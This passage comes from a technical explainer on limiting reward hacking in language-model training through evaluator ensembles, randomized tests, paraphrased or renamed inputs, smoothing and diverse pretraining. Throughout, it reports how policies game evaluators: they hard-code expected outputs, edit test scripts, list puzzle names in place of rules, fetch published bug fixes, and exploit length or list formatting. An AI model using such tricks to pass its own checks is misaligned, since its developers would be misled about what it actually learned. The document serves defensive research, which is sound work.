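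Caution also makes the robot avoid anything unfamiliar, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note would include a giant pot of gold. Worst-case planning, unlike planning with the mean, also depends on where each candidate's scale has its zero. Reward models have this problem because Bradley–Terry training leaves the zero arbitrary. If one ensemble member's scores all happen to be 5 points lower than the others', it will nearly always give the lowest score, and worst-case scoring will ignore the other members. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each candidate's score with its score for some reference behaviour. Of the references they tried, typical behaviour from training worked best. With reward models, a developer could subtract each member's score for a standard response to the same prompt.

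*Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models a related problem with human workers. An employer wants effort on two tasks, and only the worker knows which is easier. If the pay rule is public, the worker can concentrate on the easier task. An opaque rule leaves the worker unsure how much each task will pay, so a risk-averse worker spreads effort more evenly. But the worker also bears more risk for the same total effort. Ederer and colleagues identify circumstances in which opacity is still the better choice.

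The benefit depends on the worker disliking risk. A worker who cared only about average pay would game the average rate for each task. Ordinary reinforcement learning likewise maximizes average reward, so keeping the choice of evaluator secret does not, by itself, make the policy hedge.

Passing each member's score through a function that flattens out as it rises, such as the logarithm, can build risk aversion into the scores. The mean of the logarithms of the exploit's scores of 1, 1 and 0.3 is −0.40, which corresponds to a constant score of 0.67, so the honest answer ranks higher at 0.7. A square root flattens less and still leaves the exploit slightly ahead. The cap at 0.7 is another function of this kind.

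Because of the linearity result, drawing one member at random and rewarding the policy with the logarithm of that member's score has the same optimum as averaging the logarithms of all the members' scores. A developer can therefore get some risk aversion with only one evaluation per response, whereas worst-case scoring and uncertainty penalties need several members' scores for every response. The logarithm requires positive scores with a meaningful zero, so it suits judges that grade on a fixed scale better than it suits raw reward-model scores.

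### When drawing and averaging differ in practice

The equivalence concerns the optimum of the average score. Real training can depart from it in several ways.

Per-group normalization, as in GRPO, can make random draws favour different responses from averaging. Suppose one randomly drawn ensemble member scores a whole group that contains both exploits and honest answers. After division by the standard deviation, only the order of the two scores matters, not the gap between them, so the draw works like a majority vote. An exploit that scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 has a mean of 0.57, so averaging ranks it below honest answers at 0.7. But two of the three members rank it above them, so the normalized draws reinforce it on average. An exploit that scores 1, 0.65 and 0.65 has a mean of 0.77, so it wins under averaging but loses the vote. In a large group, drawing a separate member for each response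 brings the average update back into line with the mean. Another remedy is Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division.

Thresholds have a similar effect. If each member passes any answer that scores at least 0.6, the honest answer passes with all three members and the original exploit with only two, so the honest answer is more likely to pass under random draws. If the developer averages the scores before applying the threshold, both answers pass.

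A random draw can be clearly worse than the mean under best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest score after the draw and so favours responses that happened to draw a high one. For example, an exploit that scores 1, 0.4 and 0.4 with three evaluators has a mean of 0.6, so averaging never ranks it above an honest answer that scores 0.7. With a separate draw for each response, a single copy of the exploit has a one in three chance of scoring 1 and being selected. With five copies among the n responses, the chance that at least one does so is 87%.

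Clipping limits how much one update can change the probability of a response. Rad and colleagues calculate that it has no effect on the average direction of learning when updates are small. But Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards don't favour any answer on average, so something other than the average reward must have produced the gain. Clipping may have amplified habits the model already had, or the model may have seen the benchmark questions before. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

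Training may also never reach the optimal policy. Egashira and colleagues alternated between their faulty checker and a perfect one, which is in effect an ensemble of two. A correct answer passes both, while a wrong answer with the trigger word passes only the faulty one, so the optimal policy answers correctly however rarely the perfect checker is used. Using the perfect checker in one step out of ten was enough to rescue runs that had stalled. At that rate, a run that had collapsed before still collapsed, only slightly more slowly. Preventing the collapse required the perfect checker in every second step. In most of the runs, including successful ones, the policy kept using the trigger word and learned to combine it with correct answers.

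Averaging might have done better in the collapsing case, though Egashira and colleagues didn't test it. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a wrong answer with the trigger would score 0.9 and a correct one 1, and GRPO's normalization would magnify that small difference in every group that contained both. With alternation, only one step in ten scored them differently.

The equivalence also assumes that the policy can't predict which member will score its response. Suppose each of three members has its own loophole, which earns 1 from that member and 0 from the others. Exploiting any one loophole earns 0.33 on average, well below the 0.7 for an honest response. But if the choice of member depended on the prompt's topic or wording, the policy might learn to predict the member and use the matching loophole, scoring 1 every time. Drawing the member after the response is finished, independently of the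 prompt, prevents this. The member also has to be redrawn often, or the policy can adapt to one member's loophole without identifying that member.

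## Perturbing a single evaluator

A developer who has only one evaluator can still randomize it, by changing its input, its instructions, its test cases or its weights. Jakobi's method for simulators gives a way to choose the changes. The base set becomes the properties of a response that the score should depend on. The implementation aspects become everything else that can move the score, such as length, formatting, the order in which a judge reads two answers, the wording of a rubric (a list of grading criteria) or the particular inputs in a test suite. The procedure is then:

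1. List what the score should depend on.
2. List what it should ignore, and vary each of these things at random from one scoring to the next, so much that a response relying on any of them can't score well consistently.
3. Vary the things the score should depend on as well, but only slightly, to cover doubt about how the evaluator measures them. An essay judge might give accuracy a little more weight in one scoring and clarity a little more in the next.

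### A coding task

*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, gives a coding agent a folder that contains the problem, some test cases and the script that runs them. The agent can pass the tests without solving the problem by hard-coding the expected outputs, writing a program that looks them up in the test file, or editing the script. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes two faults in the evaluator itself: running only the tests that the policy can see, and treating printed output as evidence that the code works.

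The score should depend only on whether the program gives the right output for every input the specification allows, not on which inputs are in the suite, their order, the names of variables or anything the program prints along the way. So the developer generates new inputs each time a program is scored and calculates the right outputs with a trusted reference program. The time limit could also vary slightly, since running times differ between machines. Running the tests from a copy that the agent can't reach stops it from editing them, and this doesn't require randomness.

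If a program is wrong on a fraction q of the possible inputs, it passes m newly drawn tests with probability (1 − q)^m. With q = 10%, the probability is 73% for three tests, 12% for 20 and about 0.003% for 100. If the same three tests are used every time, a given program either always passes or always fails, and a policy can settle on incorrect programs that always pass. Correct programs pass every draw, so they score higher on average than incorrect ones even with only three newly drawn tests.

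Random inputs often miss rare errors. A program that fails only on an empty list will pass nearly every test unless the generator is strongly biased towards empty lists.

### An essay judge

The score should depend on whether the essay answers the question, whether its claims are true and whether its conclusion follows. A developer can vary some irrelevant factors without changing the essay, such as the wording of the rubric or, if the judge compares two essays, their order. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) randomly swapped the order when they trained a reward model that compares pairs.

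Formatting and stock phrases are part of the essay, so the developer has to strip them out or have another model paraphrase the text. Length is harder to remove as an influence, because every edit that changes it also changes the essay's quality. Cutting an essay from 800 words to 400 removes evidence, and padding it makes it worse. It is also hard to remove the influence of an essay's false claim that experts have checked it, because any faithful paraphrase keeps the claim.

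### Why averaging removes narrow errors

Let T stand for a random perturbation, such as one paraphrase out of many. The policy no longer trains on r(y) but on

r̃(y) = average over T of r(T(y))

Scoring each response under one random perturbation gives the same expected score as averaging over all the perturbations, just as with random draws from an ensemble. If a stock phrase adds 2 points but only one paraphrase in ten keeps it, the phrase adds only 0.2 points on average.

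Smoothing greatly reduces an evaluator's narrow errors but leaves its broad errors and steady preferences largely intact. Suppose a single number y describes the response and the perturbation is normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the evaluator's error is a spike of height h and width 0.1, the smoothed error at the centre of the spike is h times the chance that the noise stays within 0.05 of zero, or about 0.04h. An error 4 units wide keeps 95% of its height at the centre. If y is length and the evaluator adds b points per unit, the smoothed score does too, because the noise lengthens responses as often as it shortens them.

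Perturbation also flattens narrow peaks in true quality. Changing one digit can make the answer to a sum wrong, so adding noise to the digits would destroy the information the score should carry. The perturbation must therefore change only things that don't affect quality.

### A case where noise gives a guarantee

For image classifiers, smoothing comes with a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to an image's pixel values and return the class that the original classifier gives most often. Let p_A be the probability of that class and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then no change to the image smaller than

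R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. A change of size 1 is enough to turn one pixel value from its minimum to its maximum, or to shift 1,000 of them by 8 steps out of 255.

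The theorem's guarantee applies to the most frequent answer over the noise, so an attacker can't defeat it by averaging over the noise. It also certifies the largest radius possible given only the two probabilities.

Cohen and colleagues cite a later result for scores between 0 and 1, which shows that Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed score changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. If a response has a smoothed score of 0.5, no response within a distance of σ has a smoothed score above 0.84. This bound does not apply to reward models with unlimited scores.

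Several limits matter for evaluators:

- The guarantee is about consistency. If the most frequent answer is wrong, the theorem certifies that it stays wrong nearby.
- Smoothing doesn't change a linear classifier at all. This is the steady preference for length again.
- The original classifier has to work on noisy images, and accuracy suffers. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, the smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 was right on 67% of images, and provably right under every change smaller than 0.5 on 49%. With σ = 1, the figures were 44% and, for changes up to size 3, 12%.
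- The probabilities come from sampling, so the certificate itself has a small chance of being wrong.
- Symmetric noise certifies only a ball around the image. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes extensions to other shapes, along with a line of negative results.

The biggest difference is that an attacker on an image classifier makes a small change to a given picture, while a policy can write any response. Even a perfect guarantee around every response in the reward model's training data would provide little assurance about a response unlike all of them.

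### Reworded and reformatted responses

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests how brittle reward models are by applying 28 transformations to pairs of responses from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The transformations shouldn't change which response is better. Some wrap the text in quotation marks, introduce typing errors or paraphrase it. One adds the comment "# bad" to every line of both programs in a pair.

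Tests of ten leading reward models showed large drops in accuracy across models and input transformations, in many cases to below chance. In RewardBench's mathematics questions, the better response always had its answer in a LaTeX box and the worse one had it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats could cut accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

Wu and colleagues then used paraphrases to train a steadier reward model. For a prompt x and a response y with a recorded score s, another model wrote a paraphrase ỹ, and training minimized

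(r(x, y) − s)² + α × (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

with α = 10. The second term penalizes any difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase. The perturbation happens only while the reward model is learning, and the finished model scores each response once, as written.

| Type of question | Original pairs, standard model | Original pairs, steadier model | Transformed pairs, standard model | Transformed pairs, steadier model |
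|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

Encouragingly, training on paraphrases also helped with very different transformations. However, the model trained this way lost 2 to 6 points of accuracy on the original pairs. The standard model may have gained some of those points from artefacts such as the LaTeX box, but that can't explain the safety row, where accuracy fell on the transformed pairs too.

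The team optimized against the steadier model only lightly. They used it to pick the best of 64 responses, and separately fine-tuned a model on such picks. Llama-3-70B preferred the results to those from the standard reward model in up to 59% of comparisons, but it wasn't a fully independent judge because it had also written the training paraphrases. Because the team didn't use reinforcement learning, the policy had little opportunity to find errors that survive paraphrasing.

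Gupta and Joshi report that a policy trained with GRPO against a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps, lost 43% of its reward gain when its responses were rephrased. This suggests how much of the gain paraphrasing could remove under stronger optimization. The remaining 57% could be real improvement, errors that survive rephrasing, or both. The experiment did not include training a policy on the scores of rephrased responses.

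### Training data with shuffled artefacts

Liu and colleagues wanted a reward model to ignore artefacts that nobody had listed. They assumed that an artefact is a feature of the response alone, whereas quality depends on how the response fits its prompt, so they paired prompts with responses to other prompts.

For each prompt, the method combines the prompt's own two responses with four more from two randomly chosen examples. These six responses make 15 pairs, 14 of them new. In eight of the new pairs, only one response belongs to the prompt, and it is labelled the winner. In the other six, neither belongs, and the pair is labelled a tie. A long, neatly formatted response that won its original comparison now loses to another prompt's own responses when it appears under that prompt, so length and formatting stop predicting the winner.

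Most of these pairs were too easy to teach the model anything. The team ran a standard reward model on half of them and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2, which took the dataset from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. About 60% of the winning responses in the original data were longer than the losing ones, while in the new data the winners were shorter on average.

Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, mostly because of a 14-point gain on difficult chat questions. Reasoning accuracy fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

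Liu and colleagues also trained policies with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses without a separate reinforcement learning stage. The starting model generated five responses to each prompt, and they trained the policy on the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest. The table includes ODIN, an earlier reward model designed to remove only the effect of length. The win rates are against GPT-4.

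| Reward model | MT-Bench score | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.27 | 41.1% | 33.5% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 8.39 | 37.1% | 48.3% | 1,559 |
| Trained on shuffled responses | 8.31 | 43.3% | 52.5% | 1,723 |

Much of the improvement over the standard reward model seems to come from correcting for length, since ODIN achieves most of the same improvement. But shuffling removed the length effect without anyone having to specify it. In another test, the team added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the winning responses in the training data. Best-of-n selection with the standard reward model then favoured responses with that opening, but the model trained on shuffled data was less susceptible.

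The method can't remove artefacts that depend on the prompt. For example, flattery that refers to the user's question seems to fit that question, but under a different prompt it would lose for being off topic. The experiment also doesn't test what happens when a policy keeps searching for errors in the new reward model, because the DPO policy learned from a fixed batch of responses by the starting model.

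### Varied instructions

*PIRA* (Xue, 2025) perturbs the instructions that come before the question and answer. A language model wrote ten grading instructions, and a person revised them. During training, the reward model sees one drawn at random for each example. At scoring time, it averages over six instructions, with 12 passes for each through its value head, the small final part of the network that produces the score. Each pass uses dropout at a rate between 10% and 40%. Dropout is also on during training, as in Wellmer and Kwok's learned simulators.

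With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy on one cleaned preference dataset rose from 64.3% to 75.5%. Most of that gain came from a single instruction, which reached 73.0% without averaging. Xue also gave the instructions to two rival methods that don't average over them. Across six datasets, these methods averaged 69.1% and 69.3%, compared with 69.8% for PIRA and 65.0% for the plain reward model. The 12 passes through the value head added about 7% to the scoring time, but using six instructions multiplies the computation by six.

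Xue then trained a policy by reinforcement learning, using 1.5-billion-parameter models for the policy and reward model and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. The gold score rose and then fell with the plain reward model, but rose throughout with PIRA. This is direct evidence about exploitation, but it comes from small models and a single random seed, and no run changed only the averaging over instructions.

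The ten instructions also differ in their criteria, which include truthfulness, digressions, style, usefulness to non-experts and possible harm. Averaging over them changes what the score measures, so it belongs with step 3 of the procedure, which varies the base set. A test of step 2 would keep one criterion and reword it. Rubric dropout, which Yang and colleagues use, also varies the criteria.

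### Different tests

MBPP, a collection of short programming tasks, has about three tests per task, and a separate project has generated about 105 more for each. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 250 of these tasks, using the original tests in five runs and the generated ones in another five. Zhang preregistered the main comparisons.

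The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. Nearly half of the wrongly rewarded programs had real bugs, and the rest reflected problems with the tests. Yet on new tasks, the policies trained with the generated tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74.

The policies apparently never learned to exploit the weak tests. The share of wrongly rewarded programs was at its long-run level within the first few training steps, and the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. This is likely because a gap in one task's tests rewards a wrong program only on that task. Hard-coding outputs or editing the test script works on every task, so a policy has much more to gain from learning it. Zhang limits the conclusion to small models and 400 training steps. Both suites were fixed, so the experiment measured the value of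 more thorough tests and didn't test drawing new ones at each step.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a trick that works on every task. Each puzzle describes some trains and shows which ones go east, and the policy has to find a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The ordinary checker tests only whether the rule labels the given trains correctly, so a policy can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

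The perturbed checker renames every train and car before it applies the rule, but keeps their colours and other properties. A real rule therefore still works, while a list of the old names fails. The team trained the same 7-billion-parameter model twice for about 500 steps, changing only the checker, and recorded both checkers' scores throughout. In training with the ordinary checker, the two scores separated around step 250, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In training with the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero.

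This is the cleanest demonstration that a perturbation can prevent exploitation, because the policy trained against the perturbed evaluator and a matched run used the unperturbed one. The conditions helped, since names are irrelevant to the rule by definition and a computer can change them without changing the meaning. The evidence still comes from one run per checker on one kind of puzzle. The renaming checker also supplied both the reward and the measurement, so a gap of zero shows that the policy had stopped listing names but does not rule out tricks that survive renaming.

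### Worst-case changes to the weights

Advantage sign robustness perturbs the reward model itself. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the usual design of a reward model:

r = w · h + b

where h is a list of features from the network's last layer, w holds one weight per feature, and b is a constant. They perturb only w. The prompt, the response and the rest of the network stay as they are. There are no random draws either. The method lets w move by a distance of up to ε in any direction and calculates the worst case exactly.

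As in GRPO, training uses the advantage of each response j, which is its score minus the group's mean score:

A_j = w · (h_j − h̄)

where h̄ is the mean of the group's features. If A_j is positive, training makes the response more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. The smallest change in w that can flip the sign is

Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖

and Ono and colleagues multiply each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j.

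Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.6, but the first one's features are at a distance of 2 from the group's mean and the second one's are at a distance of 12. Their values of Δ are 0.3 and 0.05. With ε = 0.1, the first keeps two thirds of its advantage. The second gets a multiplier of −1, so training makes it less likely. The method sets ε to reverse the direction for a chosen share of each batch, which was 40% in one set of experiments.

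The perturbation to w has an effect because the method takes the worst case. Random changes to w would have no effect on average, because the score is linear in w.

The team trained policies by reinforcement learning on two tasks and used a stronger model as the gold judge. The table shows how often the judge preferred the policy's response to a human-written one. Ordinary training here means Dr. GRPO.

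| Task and policy | Before training | Ordinary training | With sign robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

On the instruction task, ordinary training left both policies worse than before, and the new method reversed this. The gains were largest where the reward model was weak. On summaries with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the new method did no better than ordinary training, and another method reached 78.3%. The new method added almost nothing to the training time.

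The new method didn't replace the KL penalty. With a very weak penalty, the gold score collapsed with or without it. The team also chose every method's settings by the gold judge's win rate, a measurement that developers usually can't make so freely. The new method also relies on any sign that is hard to flip, so if the reward model has a strong, stable preference for the wrong response, Δ is large and training follows that preference.

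### Perturbations that change the task

Perturbing a response can change what the policy learns. If a paraphraser corrects grammar or repairs a muddled argument before the judge scores the response, the policy is rewarded for the repair and isn't trained to write clearly. Wu and colleagues checked some of their paraphrases by hand but could not strictly guarantee that the meaning stayed the same.

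Generated tests have a similar problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which a language model wrote more tests to repair weak test suites. Of the new tests, 61.9% were defective and rejected the known correct solution. Running that solution on every new test would catch such defects, but only where a trusted solution exists.

Varying an evaluator's settings can also mean using bad ones. Another audit they cite compared four configurations of common mathematics checkers on correct answers written in equivalent forms. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8% of them and the most lenient 95.2%. Picking one of those two at random for each answer would reject about a quarter of the correct answers, whereas always using the lenient one would reject about 5%. Randomizing makes sense when the versions are about equally good and make different mistakes. When one is clearly better, the developer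 should use it, after checking that it doesn't accept wrong answers.

### Errors that perturbation leaves in place

Some exploits succeed no matter how the evaluator is varied. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model trained partly on repairing software, describes agents that downloaded the published fix for a bug or recovered it from leftover build files. New tests wouldn't have caught this, because the published fix is correct. The developers wanted the agent to work out the repair from the bug report, but a test suite measures only whether the repaired program works. They removed leaked solutions from the training environments and added examples of such cases to the model's earlier training.

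ChatGPT's goblins would have been difficult to address by paraphrasing for a different reason. A paraphrase that removed the creatures might also have removed the playfulness that OpenAI wanted to reward, and one that kept them would have earned the same bonus. Replacing each creature with another word would have worked, but only after someone had identified creature names as words to replace.

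## Building an ensemble whose members err differently

If an error persists under every perturbation of one evaluator, adding a second evaluator that doesn't make the error may still reduce it. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that all the members share, so an ensemble helps more when its members' errors are less similar.

### What a correlated member adds

Suppose an ensemble has J members, and each member's score for a response is the response's true quality plus an error. Across responses, every member's error has mean zero and variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The variance of the mean error is then

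Var(mean error) = [Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] / J² = σ² × [1 + (J − 1)ρ] / J

Inside the first bracket, Jσ² adds up the members' own variances, and the other term adds up the covariances of all the pairs. Independent members would give σ²/J. The number of independent members that would do as well as the actual ensemble is therefore

effective number = J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

With ρ = 0.5, four members count as 1.6 independent members and ten count as 1.8. The effective count stays below 2 however many members are added, because the formula approaches 1/ρ as J grows. With ρ = 0.1, four members count as 3.1 and the limit is 10.

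The ceiling comes from shared error. If the rest of each member's error is independent, ρ is the fraction of the error variance that the members share.

The formula assumes that the members are equally accurate. A less accurate evaluator is worth adding only if its errors are different enough from those of the existing members. If a second evaluator is added to a single one with equal weight, and their errors are uncorrelated, the variance falls as long as the standard deviation of the second one's error is less than 1.73 times that of the first. The limit drops to 1.30 times with ρ = 0.5 and to 1.05 times with ρ = 0.9.

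### Different seeds and data in fine-tuning

The least compute-intensive way to get several complete reward models is to fine-tune one pretrained model several times with different random seeds. The seed sets the order of the training data and the initial weights of the layer that outputs the score. A developer can also train each member on a different sample of the comparisons, which takes no extra computation but gives each member fewer distinct examples.

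In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tried both on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, using human comparisons of summaries. For each member, every comparison counted either double or not at all, with equal probability. They hoped the members' disagreement would show where the ensemble was likely to be wrong.

To check, they took a reward model trained on all the human data and used it to generate the labels, so they knew the correct probability for every comparison. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. Even with 42 members, disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error. Resampling the data made no significant difference.

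Disagreement between ensemble members didn't help with choosing training data either. When Gleave and Irving used it to pick 4,096 comparisons for labelling, the resulting reward models were no more accurate than ones trained on a random selection. They suspected that the members were too alike because all had started from the same pretrained model, and thought that an ensemble with thousands of members might do better. They studied only summaries.

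### Different pretraining runs

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested that suspicion in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models at each size differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of web text. The team then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

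They could therefore compare two five-member ensembles, one whose members were pretrained separately and one whose members shared a pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning. They also added a small term to the training objective that pulled the two scores in every comparison towards a sum of zero, so that the members' scales would have a common zero.

There were three tasks:

- summarizing Reddit posts, with human comparisons of summaries
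- writing an assistant's next reply in a conversation, with human comparisons of replies
- summarizing news articles accurately, with a reward model trained to judge whether one text follows from another

The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out data, where the standard deviation of their accuracy was never more than 1.2 percentage points, but they scored the responses that optimization selected differently. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, it scored the winner 2.21 points higher than an unselected summary. Reward models with the same pretraining scored the winner 1.96 points higher, and those with different pretraining scored it only 1.68 points higher, because reward models that share a pretrained model also share some of its errors.

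The table shows how often the response selected as the best of 64 summaries or 32 replies beat one from the starting policy. A larger T5 reward model provided the gold judgments, and the ensembles used their members' mean score.

| Task and size of each member | Single reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
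| Reddit summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Reddit summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Conversation, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Conversation, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Conversation, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Separate pretraining won in every row, and on summaries it gained more than twice as much as separate fine-tuning. But a single reward model of the next size up, which has fewer parameters than five smaller members combined, did better than the ensemble in three of the four possible comparisons. The exception was the conversation task, where five members of 770 million parameters each beat one of 3 billion.

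Eisenstein and colleagues also trained policies by reinforcement learning until they roughly converged, with KL penalties of several strengths. The next table shows the average score the gold judge gave on the conversation task with the smallest reward models.

| KL penalty λ | Single reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
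| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, the choice of evaluator hardly mattered. As the penalty weakened, the policy trained on a single reward model got worse immediately. The policy trained on an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately also got worse, but after more optimization and by a smaller amount. With 3-billion-parameter members, policies trained on either kind of ensemble were still improving at the weakest penalty, while the policy trained on a single reward model had begun to do slightly worse.

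These results probably make all the evaluators look better than they are, because the gold judge was trained on the same preference data. PaLM 2, a language model that hadn't seen those data, also rated the policies trained with ensembles higher, but it detected more exploitation. The win rates it gave fell as policies moved further from their starting point.

### Exploits that every member rewarded

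Neither kind of ensemble helped much on factual news summaries. Eisenstein and colleagues suspected that all the members had led their policies to the same easy way of avoiding mistakes, which was to write short summaries with few details. During training, the summaries got shorter and included fewer numbers, whichever member the policy trained on.

The other tasks had exploits too. In the human data for the conversation task, about 8% of replies were lists, among both preferred and rejected replies. After training on the ensemble whose members were pretrained separately, about half the policy's replies were lists. Training on a single member had the same effect for three of the five members. On Reddit posts, the ensemble's policy doubled both the length of its summaries and the length of the longest passage it copied from the post.

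Annotators had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying. Changing the pretraining seed doesn't remove such a bias, because every member still learns it from the same comparisons. The preference for lists is harder to explain, since lists were equally common among preferred and rejected replies. Eisenstein and colleagues propose that members extrapolate in the same way when responses are far from their training data. They were less optimistic about ensembles than Coste and colleagues, who had studied them with artificial labels earlier the same year.

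Nobody in this experiment varied the annotators or their instructions. Doing so would cost more than fine-tuning with a new seed, but it might address errors that new pretraining can't.

### Cheaper ensembles

Few developers have enough compute for five pretraining runs, so researchers in 2024 looked for ways to build an ensemble that needs little more than a single reward model does.

One design gives a single network several output layers, or heads. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) compared three linear heads on a shared body of 1.3 billion parameters with three separate reward models of the same size. In both cases the policy received the lowest of the three scores. A reward model of 6.7 billion parameters measured true quality.

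The two ensembles reached similar gold scores, averaged over three seeds, and the shared body reduced the decline that a single reward model produced. Training the shared body took one pass through the data, whereas the separate members took three passes each, or nine in total. Taking the minimum matters in this design because the mean of three linear heads is itself a linear head on the same features, which is equivalent to an ordinary single reward model.

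*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) allowed members to differ throughout the network. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each pretrained weight matrix W fixed and learns a small correction BA, so the layer uses W + BA. The thin matrices A and B often contain less than 1% as many parameters as the original model. Five members can therefore share one copy of W and add less than 5% to its size.

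Members trained this way were too similar for their disagreement to be useful. Zhai and colleagues therefore stacked the members' A matrices and added a term to the training objective that favours a large nuclear norm, which is the sum of the stacked matrix's singular values. The norm rises when members add new directions instead of repeating the same few. It is divided by the overall size of the weights so that training cannot raise the result just by making the weights bigger.

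They tested this with reward models of 350 million and 7 billion parameters. They report that it improved uncertainty estimates, and that subtracting those estimates from the reward reduced overoptimization. However, members with different weights can still make the same errors. For example, two corrections could use entirely different directions and both give high scores to lists.

Neither design changes the pretrained model, so both leave in place the similarity that Eisenstein and colleagues had identified. So does averaging the weights of several fine-tuned members into one network, another compute-saving method from that period. A later comparison, *RewardUQ* (2026), evaluated common methods of estimating a reward model's uncertainty by their accuracy and calibration. It concluded that model size and initialization mattered most, and that most earlier work could have benefited from different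 design choices. This fits the earlier results, in which larger models and separate pretraining made a clear difference.

### Different architectures and companies

A developer can also get separately pretrained members by using models that other organizations have already built. This adds differences in architecture, data and training methods, and it costs far less than pretraining five new models. But models from different companies share more errors than one might expect.

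*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. Among the 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among the 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

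Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also agreed much more. On the leaderboard with 71 models, the fitted equation predicts about 74% agreement for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, while coming from the same company adds only about 2 points. So replacing every member of an ensemble with a better model should reduce the number of errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors may be shared by all members.

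The evaluator's similarity to the policy matters too. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity of two models as

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

They calculated agreement from the probabilities the models gave each answer. Chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracy would reach, so two good models don't count as similar just because both are usually right.

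Nine language-model judges marked answers from 39 models without seeing the correct solutions. Every judge gave higher marks to models more like itself. After controlling for the accuracy of the marked models, the correlation between similarity and marks was between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, a Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Qwen model 41%.

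Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. A policy that starts out with the same errors as its evaluators can earn reward for those errors without searching for an exploit.

### Nine judges worth about two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) calculated the effective number for a panel of nine language models, most released in 2025, from seven families. The models decided whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct.

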